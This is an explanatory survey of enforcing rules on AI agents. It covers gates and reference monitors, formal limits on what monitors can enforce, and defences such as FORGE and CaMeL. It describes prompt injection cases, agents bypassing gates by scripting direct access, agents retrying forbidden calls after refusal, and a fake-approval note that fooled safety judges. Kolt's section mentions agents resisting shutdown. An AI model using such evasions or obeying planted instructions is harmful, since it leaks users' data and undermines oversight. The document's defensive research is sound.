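# Enforcing rules on autonomous AI agents: prevention, reversal, penalties, exclusion, audit and reputation

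## What does it mean to enforce a rule on an AI agent?

An AI agent is a system built on an AI model that pursues a task over several steps by acting on the world through tools. Unlike a chatbot, which returns text and leaves a person to decide what to do with it, an agent can itself send a message, run a command or pay a bill. It takes each of these actions by issuing a tool call, which is a single request that other software carries out. The agent's operator is the person or organisation that deploys it and on whose behalf it acts. The developer is the company that trained the underlying model, and is often separate from the operator.

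*Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy, 2026) calls the sequence of steps an agent takes in one run an execution path. The model picks each step based on the results so far, so the same agent can take different paths on the same task, and a path can have a handful of steps or thousands. Because an agent has no single behaviour, an engineer can't check it before switching it on in the way they could check a fixed workflow.

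Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, uses an example small enough to think with. An assistant acts for a user through two tools, one that sends an email and one that transfers money. Three rules bind it:

1. It may not email personal data to anyone outside a list of approved recipients.
2. Its transfers to any one recipient may not exceed a fixed total per day.
3. Once the user revokes its access, it may send nothing further.

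A policy is a set of rules like this, written so that a person or program can check the agent's actions against it. These three rules differ a good deal in how hard they are to check. For the payment cap, a program needs a running total for each recipient and a clock it can trust. If the cap is $500 and the assistant has already sent a supplier $450 today, another $100 would bring the total to $550 and break the rule. Revocation is a yes-or-no fact. But the first rule requires a person or program to judge whether a text contains personal data. A list of passport numbers obviously does, while "The patient in room 12 is doing better" might. Ray therefore assumes exact checks for the second and third rules, and a fallible judge with measurable error rates for the first.

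### Stating a rule and enforcing it

The easiest way to give an agent a rule is to write it into the prompt. Kaptein and colleagues write that an instruction never to email customer data without approval makes such emails less likely, but that nothing stops the email if the model issues the tool call anyway. The model may misread the instruction, or an attacker may have planted a contrary one in a document the agent reads. Similarly, a contract clause may give a bank grounds for complaint against the agent's operator, but it doesn't stop the agent from making a prohibited transfer.

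By contrast, an agent without permission to use an email tool cannot send email, whatever its model outputs. Kaptein and colleagues count withholding a tool in this way as genuine enforcement. But ordinary permissions don't take into account what the agent has already done, so an agent that may both read a confidential database and send email can leak the database through steps that are each permitted. Checks inside the agent's own code are weaker still, because an agent that can write code can in principle write code that bypasses them.

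The difference between stating a rule and enforcing it is much older than computers. Logrippo (2007), in *Normative Systems*, contrasts two ancient styles of law. "Thou shalt not steal" states a requirement without specifying what happens to a thief. Under the Code of Hammurabi, about 3,700 years old, anyone who steals livestock belonging to a god or the court must pay thirtyfold, and a thief who cannot pay is put to death. Logrippo notes that a firewall rule dropping all traffic from a named address has the same form as Hammurabi's law (an event, sometimes a condition, then an action). However, the firewall acts before any harm occurs.

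### The mechanisms in order of time

Suppose the assistant is about to send that extra $100. The first way to enforce the rule is prevention, which uses a gate, a component outside the model that allows, blocks or alters each proposed action before it takes effect. Here the gate would compare the transfer with the running total and refuse it. A gate works only if every tool call has to pass through it and it has a test it can run in time. If the test is imperfect, the gate can let a violation through (a miss) or stop a permitted action (a false block).

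If the money has already gone, the operator or the bank can attempt reversion, which means returning the affected system to its state before the action. This requires a record of the earlier state and a way to restore it, usually quickly, since the recipient may spend the money. If reversion fails, another option is compensation, a later action such as a refund that offsets the first without restoring the exact earlier state. Emails are harder to reverse than payments because a recipient can't unread them.

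In an audit, someone examines the records, perhaps months later, to establish what the agent did, which agent it was, and on whose authority it acted. The auditor needs complete logs that the agent could not have altered, and identities to link them to. An audit does not repair the harm by itself, but it is hard to know whom to punish without its findings.

A penalty imposes a loss on someone for a violation. It deters only if the detection probability (the chance that somebody finds the violation and traces it to the culprit) is high enough and the culprit owns something to lose. Some systems therefore require a stake, a deposit posted in advance that is automatically forfeited, or slashed, when a violation is proved. Exclusion removes the agent's access, credentials or right to take part, and works only if the agent cannot easily return under another identity. Loss of reputation means that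 others learn of the violation and avoid the agent or deal with it on worse terms. It is usually the slowest to take effect, and it depends on honest reports, names that last, and trading partners who have a choice.

The order is approximate. An operator can revoke a credential within seconds of spotting a problem, long before any audit. The third rule in Ray's example is itself an exclusion, and it works only if a gate blocks whatever the assistant tries to send afterwards.

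### Regimentation and sanction

Long before today's agents existed, researchers on multi-agent systems, in which many independent programs interact, separated the methods on this list that make violations impossible from those that leave them possible. *Regulated MAS* (Noriega, Chopra and colleagues, 2013) credits the distinction to Jones and Sergot, who wrote about law and computer systems in 1993. In a passage that Logrippo quotes, Jones and Sergot describe both as "normative systems", meaning sets of interacting agents, human or machine, whose behaviour is governed by norms. A norm prescribes what an agent ought to do, but the agent may do something else. The designer of a computer system can sometimes make that impossible.

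One way to enforce a rule on an agent is to make violating it impossible, which is called regimentation. *Ubi Lex, Ibi Poena* (Grossi, Aldewereld and Dignum, 2007) gives the example of a web shop that will not deliver until the customer has agreed to a card payment. The other way is to leave the violation possible and react to it. The paper reserves the word "enforcement" for this second approach, but the word ordinarily covers both, so "enforcement by sanction" is a clearer name. *An Agent-Centric Perspective on Norm Enforcement and Sanctions* (2024) makes the same distinction, calling the two approaches "regimented" and "regulated" enforcement.

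*The Norm Implementation Problem in Normative Multi-Agent Systems* (Grossi, Gabbay and van der Torre, 2009) formalizes the difference between regimentation and sanctions. It models the agents' situation as a game tree and labels every state that counts as a violation. Regimentation deletes the branches that lead to those states, so the agent cannot break the rule. Sanctions leave the branches in place and change the agent's payoffs at the end of them. In the paper's small example, the forbidden move has a payoff of 1 and the permitted move has a payoff of 0. A sanction that is certain to follow must therefore lower the payoff of the forbidden move by more than 1 for the agent to prefer the permitted move.

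For some rules, only one of the two is possible. A library, for example, cannot prevent a borrower from keeping a book past the due date. Noriega and colleagues give a banking example that is close to the assistant's situation. A bank can ensure that an account never goes overdrawn, because the balance is held on the bank's own computer, but it cannot stop the customer from writing a cheque for more than the balance. Whether an act can be prevented depends on whose system it passes through. The assistant's operator is well placed to prevent violations, provided that every tool call runs through software the operator controls. A supplier who deals with the same assistant from outside has no such control and mostly has to rely on sanctions.

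Reversion fits neither category neatly. The 2009 paper by Grossi and colleagues gives the example of a rule against throwing a six with a die. The only way to prevent a six is to forbid throwing the die, but a system that can undo throws can allow them and cancel any sixes.

Regimenting every rule that can be regimented would slow things down. Grossi and colleagues observe in the 2007 paper that if couriers had to wait while each customer opened the parcel and confirmed its condition, no damaged parcel would ever count as delivered, but every delivery would take longer. Rule-makers also cannot foresee every case. A $500 cap, for example, is the wrong rule when a boiler bursts and the repair costs more. The 2007 paper also sees value in leaving violations possible: a chess player who can make illegal moves might use one to distract an opponent, and a record of good conduct earns trust only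 where bad conduct was possible. The argument about trust is a good one, but the argument about distraction is hard to extend to software with access to somebody's bank account.

Sanctions also require further rules. Grossi and colleagues distinguish the rule itself from a check rule, which says who must look for violations, and a reaction rule, which says what must follow. In their example, a transplant organisation may not use racial data to allocate organs, an inspector must make random checks every two months, and a hospital that breaks the rule must pay a fine. Somebody must then make sure that the inspector does the checks. In human institutions, this chain continues upwards until it reaches a body, such as a supreme court, whose errors nobody punishes. The 2007 paper argued that one level is enough for software, because the designer programs the referee and can rely on it to follow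 its program. The paper also warned that this assumption might not last. The assumption fails for the first rule in Ray's example, where the referee has to identify personal data and sometimes gets it wrong.

### Kolt's argument

The game-tree account of sanctions assumes that an agent has a payoff and responds when it changes. In *Governing AI Agents*, the legal scholar Kolt (2026) doubts that AI agents fit that description. Kolt starts from the economics and law of delegation, in which a principal has an agent act for it but cannot fully observe what the agent does. The standard remedies are incentives before the work begins, monitoring during it, and enforcement afterwards. Kolt argues that all three may fail when the agent is an AI system.

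Incentives such as profit shares and fines rely on self-interest, which an AI agent arguably lacks. A developer could perhaps build some in, but an agent that cared about its own money would have a conflict of interest whenever it handled someone else's, which is the problem agency law exists to solve. Kolt adds that the trouble with AI agents is often competence rather than loyalty. If a customer-service agent misstates company policy in an unfamiliar situation, a bonus wouldn't help, because the mistake doesn't come from a bad motive.

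Monitoring can only find problems, and the speed and number of AI agents make even that difficult. Monitoring is never complete even with human agents, partly because people delegate work they lack the skill to judge. AI agents can work faster than anyone can follow, in as many copies as the operator chooses to run, and they can take steps whose purpose an observer cannot understand. Asking a person to approve each important action helps only up to a point. Kaptein and colleagues note that a fleet of agents produces more requests than people can meaningfully review, and that a reviewer under time pressure may approve requests without properly examining them. Other AI systems could monitor the agents, which Kolt regards as promising but perilous because the monitors share the agents' weaknesses.

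Kolt considers enforcing rules after a violation through termination, legal penalties and informal sanctions such as damage to reputation. Shutting an agent down may be expensive if a business depends on it, and difficult if the agent can resist. Fines, prison and disgrace would not obviously deter a system that doesn't value money, liberty or reputation. Training an agent to value its liberty would give it a reason to resist shutdown.

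The argument is conceptual, and experiments are needed to find out whether a threat changes what a present-day agent does. It applies mainly to sanctions that target the agent itself, and does little to weaken the case for gates. A gate can block a transfer whatever the agent values, and a program can keep a running total without any insight into the model's reasoning. Speed is also less of a problem when the checker is software. Kolt concedes that AI agents are easier to monitor than human ones in one respect, because developers can design them to record their own activities automatically and in detail. Even with such records, it remains hard to judge whether an agent should have done what it did.

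### Whom a sanction can reach

Suppose the assistant has broken the payment cap. A fine may mean nothing to it, so the bank must decide whom or what to target instead. The most direct target is the running instance, the particular execution of the program that made the transfer. Stopping it prevents further harm from that run but achieves very little as a punishment, since the instance would have ended with its task anyway and the operator can start an identical copy a moment later.

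Many unrelated operators may be using the model behind the instance at once, so withdrawing it would affect all of them. Retraining might correct the fault, but normally only the developer can do that. A more practical target is the account, meaning the email address, payment key or login through which the assistant acts. Suspending it takes effect immediately, but an agent or its operator can abandon a name with a bad record and return under a new one, which is called identity reset.

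That leaves people and companies. Noriega and colleagues argue that software agents in commerce merely represent people, so the rules apply to those people, who must bear the consequences. They give the example of a business owner who has an accountant prepare a government filing and is responsible for it unless the accountant broke the rules of accountancy. By analogy, the operator would be responsible for the assistant's transfers, and the developer for faults in the model that no operator could reasonably have caught. But the operator can be hard to find, particularly when one agent has created others to do part of the work, as Kolt describes. The operator may also be judgment-proof, meaning it has too few assets to pay a penalty large enough to deter.

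Sanctions on people affect the agent indirectly. Grossi and colleagues wrote in 2007 that punishing a simple software agent is less a punishment for the agent than "an incentive for the developer to redesign the agent". Kolt likewise cites legal scholars who argue that the producers of AI systems may care a great deal about their reputations even if the systems do not. An operator who has paid a fine for the assistant's overspending can switch to a different model, stop using the assistant for payments, or install the gate that would have blocked the transfer.

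## Which rules can be made impossible to break?

An operator who wants a gate can draw on more than fifty years of work on access control, the branch of computer security that deals with which people and programs may use which files, accounts and devices. Its central idea is the reference monitor, a component that checks every attempt to use a protected resource and refuses the ones the policy forbids. The idea spread after a 1972 study for the US Air Force led by James P. Anderson. In an operating system, the reference monitor makes its check when a program tries to open a file, and for an AI agent it would do so when the agent tries to call a tool.

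### Four requirements

A reference monitor must be non-bypassable, meaning that no route to the resource avoids it. Suppose the assistant has an email tool behind a gate but can also run code. It can write a short script that contacts the mail server directly, bypassing the gate. The operator can close this route by giving the mail password only to the gate, but there may be others. Schneider (2000) points out in *Enforceable Security Policies* that a rule against sending messages holds only if its author has identified every way to send one, including obscure ones.

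The monitor must also be invoked on every call. In *The Verifier Tax*, Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026) tested agents whose proposed actions first went to a verifier, which was the same language model with a different prompt. After three rejections in one turn, the system carried out the last proposal anyway. This kept the experiment moving, and they counted any resulting violations. But a payment gate built the same way would approve an agent's last request after rejecting three in one turn.

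A tamper-proof monitor is one that the agent cannot alter. If the assistant can edit the file that holds the running total for the payment cap, it can reset the total to zero.

Finally, the monitor must be evaluable, which means simple enough for people to test thoroughly or prove correct. In *LEANGUARD*, Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026) wrote 45 rules for customer-service agents in 583 lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs. They proved that their gate's decisions always match the formal meaning of the rules. The proof does not cover the translation of the English policy into formal rules, which they drafted with a language model and corrected by hand. Such translations are often wrong. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a review of 38 studies, cites a benchmark on which only 25% to 34% of language models' translations into a formal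 planning language had the right meaning.

### Least privilege and the confused deputy

The principle of least privilege, which Saltzer and Schroeder set out in 1975, is that each program should have only the access its task requires. An assistant that pays invoices doesn't need to read the payroll, and without that access it can't leak salaries, whether by mistake or because of an attacker. Schneider observes that permissions defined in terms of files and devices are often too coarse for this, because the access a program needs depends on what it is doing. A customer-service agent needs the records of the customer it is helping and nobody else's. In one of their policies, Sankar and colleagues require an exact grant for every effect of a tool call and, for sensitive changes, a fresh confirmation that works only once. The confirmation covers one action with its exact details, so a user who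 approves a $100 transfer has not approved a $1,000 transfer or a second $100 transfer.

A system can record permissions by keeping a list, for each resource, of who may use it. Alternatively, it can issue capabilities, which are unforgeable tokens that each name a resource and what the holder may do with it. With an ordinary bank login, the bank identifies the assistant and looks up everything the assistant may do. A capability might permit only transfers to one supplier, up to $500, today. If the assistant hands part of its work to another agent, it can pass on only that token.

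Capabilities help with the confused deputy problem, in which someone tricks a program into misusing its authority. In the classic case, a compiler on a shared computer had permission to write to the directory that held the billing records. A user told it to save its debugging output under the name of the billing file, and the compiler overwrote the bills. The permission check succeeded because the compiler was allowed to write to that file, even though the user wasn't.

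AI agents are easy to confuse in this way because instructions and data reach the model as the same stream of text. Kaptein and colleagues describe a prompt injection attack in which a customer-service agent opens a support ticket, follows instructions an attacker planted in it, and discloses account data. The agent is allowed to read accounts and answer tickets, so its actions would pass a permissions check. With capabilities, the ticket could come with a token for only its author's account, and a request for anyone else's data would fail. But software outside the model has to tie each token to the request it came with, as a system called CaMeL attempts to do. If the agent holds tokens for every account and chooses among them itself, it is as easy to trick as before.

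Ray tested whether language models can spot a confused deputy. The test used 123 pairs of cases from AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents do office tasks while attackers plant instructions in the material they read. Both cases in a pair contained the same tool call and the same text, but the instruction came from the user in one and from a tool's output in the other. A checker that looked only at the call could do no better than chance. A model with 7 billion parameters rated the unauthorised case as riskier in 116 pairs. A model with 3 billion did so in 15 and gave equal scores in the other 108. A gate against confused deputies therefore needs a record of where each instruction came from and a checker capable of using it.

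### What a monitor can enforce

Even a perfect reference monitor cannot enforce every rule. Schneider worked out the limit for monitors that follow a program step by step and halt it when the next step would break a rule. Because these monitors must decide from the program's behaviour so far, they can enforce only safety properties. These are rules whose every violation is detectable after a finite number of steps, and which no later step can correct.

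"Never send a message after reading a file" is a safety property. Schneider enforces it with a two-state machine. The machine starts in a state that permits everything. When the program first reads a file, the machine moves to a state that permits everything except sending. It only has to store whether the program has read a file, however long the program runs.

By contrast, "nobody waits forever for the printer" is not a safety property, because however long someone has waited, their turn could still come. Adding a 60-second limit would make it a safety property, but a monitor still could not enforce it, because halting a program does not stop the clock. A monitor also cannot enforce a rule that secret data must not influence public output, because whether it does depends on all the runs the program could have made, and the monitor has access to only one. In practice, operators enforce a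 stricter rule that implies the one they want, such as the ban on sending after reading, and accept that this blocks some harmless messages.

*Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2005) studies a more powerful kind of monitor, the edit automaton, which can hold an action back and release it later, or insert an action that the program did not request. In the paper, a monitor succeeds if the actions it outputs always obey the rule and it leaves unchanged any run that already obeys the rule. Without the second condition, a monitor could succeed by blocking everything.

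Suppose a rule requires any program that takes an action to eventually write an audit entry. A monitor that can only halt programs cannot enforce this rule, because the program might still write the entry later. An edit automaton can enforce it by holding back every action while reporting success to the program, then releasing the actions once the program writes the entry. If the program never writes it, none of the actions take effect. Databases handle transactions in much the same way.

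Even an edit automaton cannot enforce some rules. Suppose a program must close every file it opens, and it always opens the next file before closing the last. It closes every file eventually, but they are never all closed at once, so a monitor waiting for that moment would wait forever. The monitor must also fake the actions it holds back. Ligatti and colleagues point out that it cannot fake sending an email, because a program waiting for the reply would never get one.

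### Payments and confirmations

Many of an agent's most important tool calls, like that email, cannot be taken back. Ray asks what a gate can enforce if this is true of every action and the gate must decide on each one before it happens. Ray first assumes that the gate's tests never make mistakes. The gate can then enforce a rule without interfering with any run that obeys it if and only if the rule is a safety property and the gate can work out from the actions so far whether the next one would break it. The gate enforces the rule by refusing any action that would break it. The limit is therefore safety properties again, because edit automata could enforce more only by holding actions back.

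Suppose the rule is that every payment must eventually be followed by a confirmation, and the assistant proposes to pay a supplier $100. The gate has the same information whether the assistant will send the confirmation an hour later or never send it, so it must make the same decision in both cases. Blocking the payment would stop a legitimate one in the first case, and allowing it would let the rule be broken in the second, after the money has gone. Watching the assistant afterwards doesn't help, because the confirmation could still arrive at any later moment. Substituting another action for the payment doesn't help either, because a different action would alter a legitimate run and an equivalent payment would raise the same problem.

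An edit automaton would hold the payment until the assistant sent the confirmation, and then release both. That works if the payment can wait, but not if the confirmation has to quote the bank's reference number for a completed transfer. It also works only because Ray's rule lets one confirmation cover all earlier payments. If each payment needs its own confirmation and the payments overlap, the problem is the same as with the overlapping files, and an edit automaton fails too.

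Operators can often replace such a rule with one that a gate can enforce. In Schneider's example, once a seller has taken a customer's money, a monitor forbids the seller to do anything except provide the service. Similarly, a gate could block all of the assistant's other tool calls until the assistant has confirmed its last payment. The assistant might still stop without confirming, but it would leave at most one payment unconfirmed. Operators could also provide a single tool that makes the payment and then sends the confirmation, so that the confirmation does not depend on the model.

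### Rules that depend on earlier actions

Two of the three rules in Ray's example, the payment cap and the revocation rule, are safety properties that a program can check exactly. Revocation needs only a two-state machine like Schneider's. The cap needs running totals, which are slightly harder to keep than they look because tool calls take time. Suppose the limit is $500, the assistant has already sent a supplier $450, and it now proposes two transfers of $40 almost at once. Either one would bring the total to $490, but together they would bring it to $530. The gate that Sankar and colleagues built therefore records a reservation before each call runs and counts it against any quota. If no reply comes, the reservation stays, since the money may have been sent.

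Both rules depend on what the assistant has done before, and so do many others. Kaptein and colleagues argue that the violations organisations worry about most are usually properties of sequences, like the leak through a database read and an email. When Sankar and colleagues ran five models as customer-service agents, their gate stopped 1,702 calls, and 411 of these lacked some required earlier step. Mostly the agent had acted before verifying the customer's identity or looking up the record. (Two rules stricter than the benchmark's own policy accounted for 164 of the 411.)

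Some sequences involve more than one agent. Kaptein and colleagues imagine a bank that must keep its advisory and trading businesses apart. The advisory agent reads about a pending deal and then asks the trading agent for help with a task. After the trading agent answers, the advisory agent may hold information from both businesses, although neither agent has broken a rule by itself. A gate that keeps a separate history for each agent would miss this, which is why FORGE, the system in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026), tracks dependencies between agents. But Dantas and colleagues found that the guarantees of existing runtime monitors cover only single steps or short stretches of a task.

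Rules that use counters can also be hard to check for mistakes. Ray proves that no program can determine, for every policy with two counters that can go down as well as up, whether it would ever block anything. Caps and revocation avoid this problem because they need only totals that never fall and facts that a gate can store in a fixed amount of memory.

### Misses and false blocks

The rule against emailing personal data to unapproved recipients is also a safety property, since a single email breaks it. But the gate that enforces this rule relies on a fallible judge, usually a language model that gives each action a risk score. The gate blocks every action that scores above a threshold chosen by the operator. If the threshold is high, an email saying "The patient in room 12 is doing better" may get through, but a threshold low enough to block it may also block many harmless messages.

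Ray measured this trade-off on 60 hand-labelled tool calls. With a 3-billion-parameter judge, the strictest of three gate settings missed 7% of violations and wrongly blocked 58% of permitted calls. A looser setting missed 12% and wrongly blocked 15%, and the loosest missed 15% and wrongly blocked 9%. With a 7-billion-parameter judge, the gate missed 6% of violations and wrongly blocked 3% of permitted calls.

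A result that Neyman and Pearson published in 1933 implies that there is a best possible curve of this kind for any given evidence. Once the operator has fixed an acceptable miss rate, they can get the fewest false blocks by ranking actions by how much more often their evidence occurs among violations than among permitted actions, and blocking from the top of the ranking. A wrapper that rescales the judge's score, or applies further rules to it, still uses the same evidence, so it can't beat the best curve. A second judge, or a record of which files the email's text came from, adds new evidence and may improve the curve.

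Even a low miss rate can be too high if the agent has many chances. If a judge misses 5% of violations and an attacker gets 20 independent attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%.

Ray also compared 23 judges on 97 users' tasks and 35 attackers' goals from AgentDojo. The judges scored a random violation above a random permitted item 66% to 86% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, and larger models were not consistently better. Ray then set thresholds with a statistical method that keeps the expected miss rate below a chosen target, provided that the violations used for calibration resemble those that occur in use. With a 5% target, the gate blocked everything for all 23 judges, because only half of the 35 violations were available for calibration, too few to support so low a rate. With a 10% target, Google's Gemma-2-9B missed 1% of violations but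 wrongly blocked 78% of permitted items.

A real gate could probably do better than this. The judges had only the text of each instruction, without the tool call or the events leading up to it, and some attackers' goals look innocent out of context. The panel also left out the strongest current models.

But a real gate may face someone trying to fool it. Ray added a short note to each violation claiming an administrator had already approved it. For 8 of the 11 judges in this test, the miss rate rose by 20 to 60 percentage points, and for Gemma-2-9B it went from 23% to 80%. The results for the other three, including two Claude models whose miss rates fell, could be due to chance. Such a note doesn't affect the payment cap or the revocation rule, because neither check relies on a judge to interpret the text.

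### What happens after a block

The best-possible curve applies to a fixed stream of proposed actions. A real agent's stream changes after each refusal, because the refusal becomes part of the text the model uses to produce its next step. Ray imagines two agents that behave identically until a gate blocks them, after which one stops and the other tries a new violation. Without a gate, both would produce the same logs and get the same scores from the judge, so an operator could not use this evidence to predict how often the gate would have to block actions.

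Ray ran a 7-billion-parameter agent through 949 AgentDojo episodes three times, once without a gate and once with each of two gates.

| Gate | Calls blocked | Successful attacks | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 45 | 25.4% |
| 7-billion-parameter judge, high threshold | 12% | 30 | 24.3% |
| 3-billion-parameter judge, lower threshold | 78% | 4 | 18.0% |

The stricter gate stopped nearly all the attacks, but only by blocking most of what the agent tried to do. In the office-work episodes, where no attack succeeded even without a gate, the stricter gate cut task completion from 26% to 16%. Fewer attacks succeeded with the more permissive gate, but the difference could be due to chance.

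Ray then reran the 389 episodes from the parts of the benchmark where attacks had sometimes worked, and compared the results episode by episode. With the stricter gate, 34 attacks succeeded only without the gate and 5 succeeded only with it. With the more permissive gate, the numbers were 29 and 22. Ray takes the attacks that succeeded only with a gate as proof that blocking can push an agent into a different attack. That is plausible, but the evidence is weaker than Ray suggests, because some of the differences may just be variation between runs. On these same 389 episodes, the agent without a gate fell for 45 attacks in the first run and 38 in the second.

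Other experiments show more directly that agents often retry an action after it is refused. In *MENTOR* (2026), agents repeated a blocked call, or tried other forbidden calls, until they used up their budget. When Sankar and colleagues told agents only that a call had not gone through, one small model tried each forbidden action almost twice on average. Across all five models, agents later met the missing requirement and completed the action in 5.5% of cases. Telling them which rule they had broken, with a hint, raised this to 9.1%. Sah and colleagues likewise found that at most about a fifth of episodes with a blocked action ended in success.

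The outcome also depends heavily on whether the block was correct. *Influence Is Not Authority* (2026) examined AttriGuard, a defence against prompt injection. The agent still did what the user had authorised in 12 of the 13 cases where AttriGuard correctly blocked an unauthorised action, but in none of the 9 where it wrongly blocked an authorised one. A correct block can even help an agent finish its task. In *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026), exact checks before each action raised task success because they stopped agents from silently corrupting data that the rest of the task depended on.

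## How well does blocking work on deployed agents, and what does it cost?

FORGE, the system in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, enforces rules that depend on an agent's earlier actions. It records every message and tool result that may have influenced an action, and uses that record to check the action against written rules before it takes effect. Like any reference monitor, FORGE treats the program it supervises as untrusted, so its protection doesn't depend on the model detecting an attack.

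### FORGE step by step

Suppose a user asks an agent to summarise a vendor's document and email the summary. Someone has planted an instruction in the document to send internal data to an outside address. FORGE's rule blocks an action if it sends something to an external recipient and both untrusted input and sensitive data have influenced it. The attack then goes like this:

1. The agent opens the vendor's document. FORGE records the tool call and its result, and labels the result untrusted.
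2. Following the planted instruction, the agent opens a confidential file. FORGE labels the contents sensitive.
3. The model proposes an email to the outside address. Both texts were part of the model's input, so FORGE links each of them to the proposed email, which inherits both labels.
4. FORGE finds that the email meets every condition of the rule and blocks it. The agent receives an explanation and can try something else.

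Sensitivity labels follow data through any number of steps. If the agent copies the confidential data into a note and a colleague's agent reads the note, whatever that agent writes next also counts as sensitive. The rules are written in Datalog, a database query language that suits such chains because a rule can take its own results as input. In tests on customer-service tasks, the check typically took less than a millisecond.

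FORGE can't detect which parts of its input a model used, so it treats every part as used. Once an agent has read both the vendor's document and a confidential file, this rule stops it from emailing anyone outside the company, even to confirm a meeting time. Overlooking an input that the model did use would be worse, because it could let a leak through.

In a small test, an agent using GPT-4.1-mini sent top-secret merger plans to the attacker in all five trials, despite a written instruction not to leak data. With a blocking rule in place, nothing leaked in five trials, and the agent still completed a harmless summary every time.

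The larger test used AgentDojo with GPT-4o as the agent, and covered 97 ordinary tasks and 949 attacked runs, each repeated five times. In this test FORGE enforced a different policy, which checks whether the user asked for each action's effect and whether its recipient or target came from an acceptable source. The researchers compared this with a stricter policy, taken from a system called FIDES, that blocks any consequential action once untrusted text has entered the agent's context. In every row below, the agent also received a reminder of the user's request after each batch of tool results.

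| Defence | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed, no attack | Tasks completed under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reminder only | 14.1% | 83.7% | 72.5% |
| List of allowed tools | 3.1% | 73.4% | 69.5% |
| FORGE, checking each action's source | 0.9% | 62.5% | 63.8% |
| FORGE, FIDES policy | 0.6% | 33.2% | 34.4% |

FORGE's own policy stopped nearly all the attacks, but it also made the agent fail about a quarter of the ordinary tasks it would otherwise have completed. The list of allowed tools, which a model picks after reading the user's request, gave most of that protection with about half as many failures. FORGE's extra protection is probably worth the additional failures for an agent that moves money, but probably not for one that books meeting rooms.

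GPT-4o is an old model, and some newer ones rarely follow planted instructions even without a gate. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, has an "auto mode" in which a model-based classifier checks each tool call and blocks those it classifies as dangerous. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a test that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs, with 72 attack scenarios run ten times each. Without a gate, attacks succeeded 0.09% of the time on average against Anthropic's newest Claude models and 19% of the time against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. With each company's automatic reviewer switched on, the rates were 0% and 5.8%. The testers had optimised the attacks against an older Claude model, so attacks tailored to the newer ones might succeed more often.

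### CaMeL and its successors

CaMeL (Debenedetti et al., 2025) fixes the agent's steps before the agent reads anything untrusted. One model receives the user's request and writes a short program to carry it out, without reading the emails or web pages involved. Another model, which has no tools, reads that material and returns values such as a date or an amount. Ordinary software then runs the program. It labels each value with where it came from and who may read it, and checks rules about those labels at every tool call (*CaMeLoT*, 2026).

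Suppose a user asks the assistant to pay a supplier's latest invoice. The program finds the invoice, extracts the amount and pays the supplier. An instruction planted in the invoice can't add a step that sends an email, but it could still change the amount, so CaMeL needs rules about values as well as a fixed program.

CaMeL solved 77% of AgentDojo's tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended system, according to *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (Aljumaily, Alseelawi and Alshabandar, 2026). CaMeL does much worse when the agent can't know its next step until it has read something, as when a user says "do whatever is on the list Maria sent me". *ActGov* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) tested it on AgentDyn, a benchmark with many tasks of this kind, and it completed none of them with any of four models. However, *ActGov* adapted CaMeL to its own set-up, where it completed only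 18% to 31% of ordinary AgentDojo tasks, so this version was probably weaker than the original.

The paper's own system, ActGov, lets the agent choose its steps as it goes and checks each one against a policy. On AgentDyn with DeepSeek-v4-pro, it cut the attack success rate from 8.6% to 0.7%, but task completion fell from 77% to 60%.

*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) found that CaMeL's protection can fail when agents work together, even if each of them runs CaMeL. In the paper's example, a coordinating agent gets job applicants' details from a database agent and asks a notification agent to send a colleague a summary. The notification agent treats everything in that request as a trusted instruction from its user. If the database contains a planted instruction, the summary carries it into the request, and the notification agent emails the applicants' details to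 an outsider. The paper extends CaMeL to prevent this by sending instructions and untrusted data through separate channels. On a multi-agent version of AgentDojo, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent, and 0.0% with the extension. Agents completed fewer tasks with the extension, but the loss was modest for the strongest models.

*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) adapted the design to agents that operate a computer by looking at its screen. Since the planning model isn't allowed to see the screen, it has to write a plan with branches for everything the agent might meet, such as a cookie banner. These plans contained about 41 tool calls on average, compared with 5 on AgentDojo. The system kept up to 57% of the performance of frontier models. Attackers can't add steps to the plan, but they can steer the agent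 into a branch that suits them, for example by disguising an advertisement as a cookie banner.

### Checks that help the agent finish

In *Reason Less, Verify More*, exact checks raised an agent's task success at a simulated airline. The airline's booking software carries out any well-formed request, even one the airline's policy forbids. In 78% of the tasks that the agent, GPT-4o mini, failed, it left wrong data in the database without triggering an error message. The researchers added the checks as four short programs that read the database before each change. They blocked cancellations of ineligible bookings, incorrect bag prices, changes to the number of passengers, and changes to records the agent hadn't read.

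Task success rose from 29.6% to 42.0% over 250 runs, and from 30.8% to 43.1% in a repeat with 750 runs. Nearly all of the gain came from the cancellation check, which was right all 161 times it blocked something. Another check was right only 5% of the time, so operators need to measure each check separately. The checks added little in a simulated shop whose software already refused forbidden changes. With the stronger GPT-5.2, success at the airline rose from 61.2% to 71.6%, but the researchers didn't repeat that experiment.

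FORGE produced a similar pattern on the same benchmark. Across three frontier models, average success rose from 74.7% to 81.5% on airline tasks but only from 86.3% to 87.4% on shop tasks. Blocking helps most when the forbidden action would have ruined the task and nothing else would have stopped it. On AgentDojo, however, FORGE's policy also blocked actions that the user's task required.

### Writing and maintaining the policy

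A closely fitted policy blocks less legitimate work, but someone has to write it. *Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) presents a gate for agents that run commands on a computer. Tether runs each command in a disposable layer over the file system, holds back network requests, and records what the command does. It then keeps or discards the results according to the policy. In runs where Tether could track every action, it blocked all 344 attacks and interrupted 74 of 1,590 harmless runs (4.7%). In 50 of those 74, the agent had edited a protected file without being asked to. In another 17, a command such as a broad text search had incidentally opened secret files.

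This accuracy required 24 rules, plus lists of permitted files and hosts tailored to each task. Sistla and colleagues describe writing a realistic policy as tedious and error-prone. They used computer-checked proofs to confirm that their policy met seven requirements, including that secret data never leaves the local machine.

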